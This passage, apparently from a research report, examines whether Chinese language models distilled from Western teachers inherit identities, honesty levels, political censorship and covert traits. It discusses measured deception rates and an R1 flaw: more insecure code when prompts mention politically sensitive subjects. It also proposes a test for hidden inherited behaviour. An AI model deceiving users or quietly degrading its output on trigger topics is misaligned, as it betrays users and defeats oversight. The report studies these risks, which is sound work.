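K3's honesty matches both GPT-5.2's and Claude's, and it could also be Moonshot's own work, so it does not identify a teacher. K3 uses Claude's honesty preface an eighth as often as Sonnet does, and its punctuation is like GPT-5.2's. These differences in style count against K3 being Claude under another name. But Sonnet may be the wrong comparison, because the campaigns Anthropic describes mostly targeted its larger Opus models, and American officials named Fable 5 as K3's teacher.

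GLM changed more when a prompt gave it Claude's name, but part of the change was a caricature of Claude. It began to use "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, while Sonnet used the phrase in 1%. Most of the improvement in its honesty was not specific to Claude. Other assistant identities lowered its deception rate to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%.

### Political slant and censorship

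CAISI measures censorship by the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers support. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's share was about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, the model did not inherit Claude's openness about Chinese politics when answering in Chinese. The difference between languages suggests that Chinese training text, or later training by Moonshot, caused the slant.

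Just Security writes that CAISI has found stronger ideological alignment in each new Chinese model. K2 Thinking doesn't fit that trend easily, because in Chinese it only matched a DeepSeek model that was six months older.

Censorship can be built into a model's weights or into the software around them, and the identity experiments found both. Qwen3-235B gave no uncensored answers on six sensitive subjects, whatever identity the prompt assigned. With K3, Moonshot's interface rejected 40 of 48 questions before they reached the model. The model answered the other eight, about Xinjiang, with the official line. A state that downloads K3 does not get that filter, but the test shows little about how the model would answer the blocked questions without it.

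GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% when told that it was Claude. The rate was 62% to 81% when GLM was told only that its developer was a Western laboratory, and 27% when told that its developer was in Beijing. The increase under the Claude prompt therefore doesn't show that GLM has a hidden Claude identity. GLM can evidently give both kinds of answer, and which kind it gives depends mostly on where it is told its developer is. A state that built on GLM and gave it a local name might get frank answers in testing but evasive ones when prompts imply a Chinese setting.

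States that distil Chinese models need to know how far a political slant spreads into other topics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2025 study that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. It also cites R1dacted, a study that found censorship in R1's weights when researchers ran the model locally. A filter that removes only political questions would leave the tourism answers in a student's training set. In Conmy's laboratory experiment, a Llama student picked up Qwen's denials from answers that hardly mentioned China, which shows that such a set can be enough to pass on a slant.

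Lee and colleagues measured how similar R1's six students are to their teacher, but did not measure their politics. The two Llama students would be better for testing inherited censorship, because any censorship in the four Qwen students could have come from their base models.

DeepSeek's use of Claude to write censorship-safe replies makes it harder to compare teacher and student. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 95% of the sensitive questions openly in the identity experiments. But a teacher can write evasive answers on request, and a student trained on them may become evasive by default. The evasiveness then comes from the instruction the teacher was given, much as in the experiments that told a teacher to love owls. Testing Claude under ordinary conditions would not explain the student's behaviour.

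### Why some traits pass and others disappear

Later training can remove a trait, but apparently only if it covers the relevant behaviour. Instruction training cut Qwen2.5-72B's strict identity score from 21.1% to zero. DeepSeek's R1 scored 29% after reasoning training, compared with 25% for V3, the model it was built on. Lee and colleagues suggest that R1's extra training included little about identity.

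A model that names its maker correctly may also have inherited other traits, because names are easy to remove from training data. A developer can search the data for "Claude" or "OpenAI" and replace the words, but can't search for a habit of reasoning or a slight preference in the same way. Phi-4 seldom named the wrong maker, yet its answers to mathematics problems scored 4.40 for similarity to those of GPT-4o, slightly above the score for an older version of GPT-4o (4.31). Qwen2.5-72B also scored 4.40, so the similarity may come partly from the way any capable model solves such problems.

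This would account for much of what the released models do. Refusals are rare in the collected answers, and distillers have reason to delete them. Chinese developers deliberately train their models' political answers, which may overwrite what the models learned from the teacher. A model can still call itself by the wrong name in a language or phrasing that the developer forgot to check. None of these pressures strongly affects a trait that neither the teacher's owner nor the student's developer knows about.

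### The lack of a covert case

The closest thing to a covert trait in these models is a flaw in the code R1 writes. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, according to CEIAS. Severe flaws became as much as 50% more likely when the prompt mentioned subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. A user whose program worked would probably not notice them. The finding does not show that anyone planted the behaviour, because training on political subjects could have affected the code by accident. It also concerns a possible teacher model, so it is not evidence that a student model inherited the flaw.

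None of these studies documents a covert trait that a national model inherited from a foreign teacher. False names, slogans and missing refusals are visible to anyone who asks the right question. The identity experiments came closest to searching for a hidden trait, but they tested for behaviour that the researchers already associated with Claude, so they would have missed a preference that nobody suspected.

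The Llama models distilled from R1 would allow a more direct test, since anyone can download them, R1 and the original Llama models. A researcher could give all of them CrowdStrike's programming tasks, with and without the sensitive subjects. If including those subjects increased the flaws in R1 and the distilled models but not in the original Llama models, inheritance would be a likely explanation. The researcher would also need to test a Llama model trained on another teacher's reasoning, in case learning to reason at length is enough to change how a model writes code.
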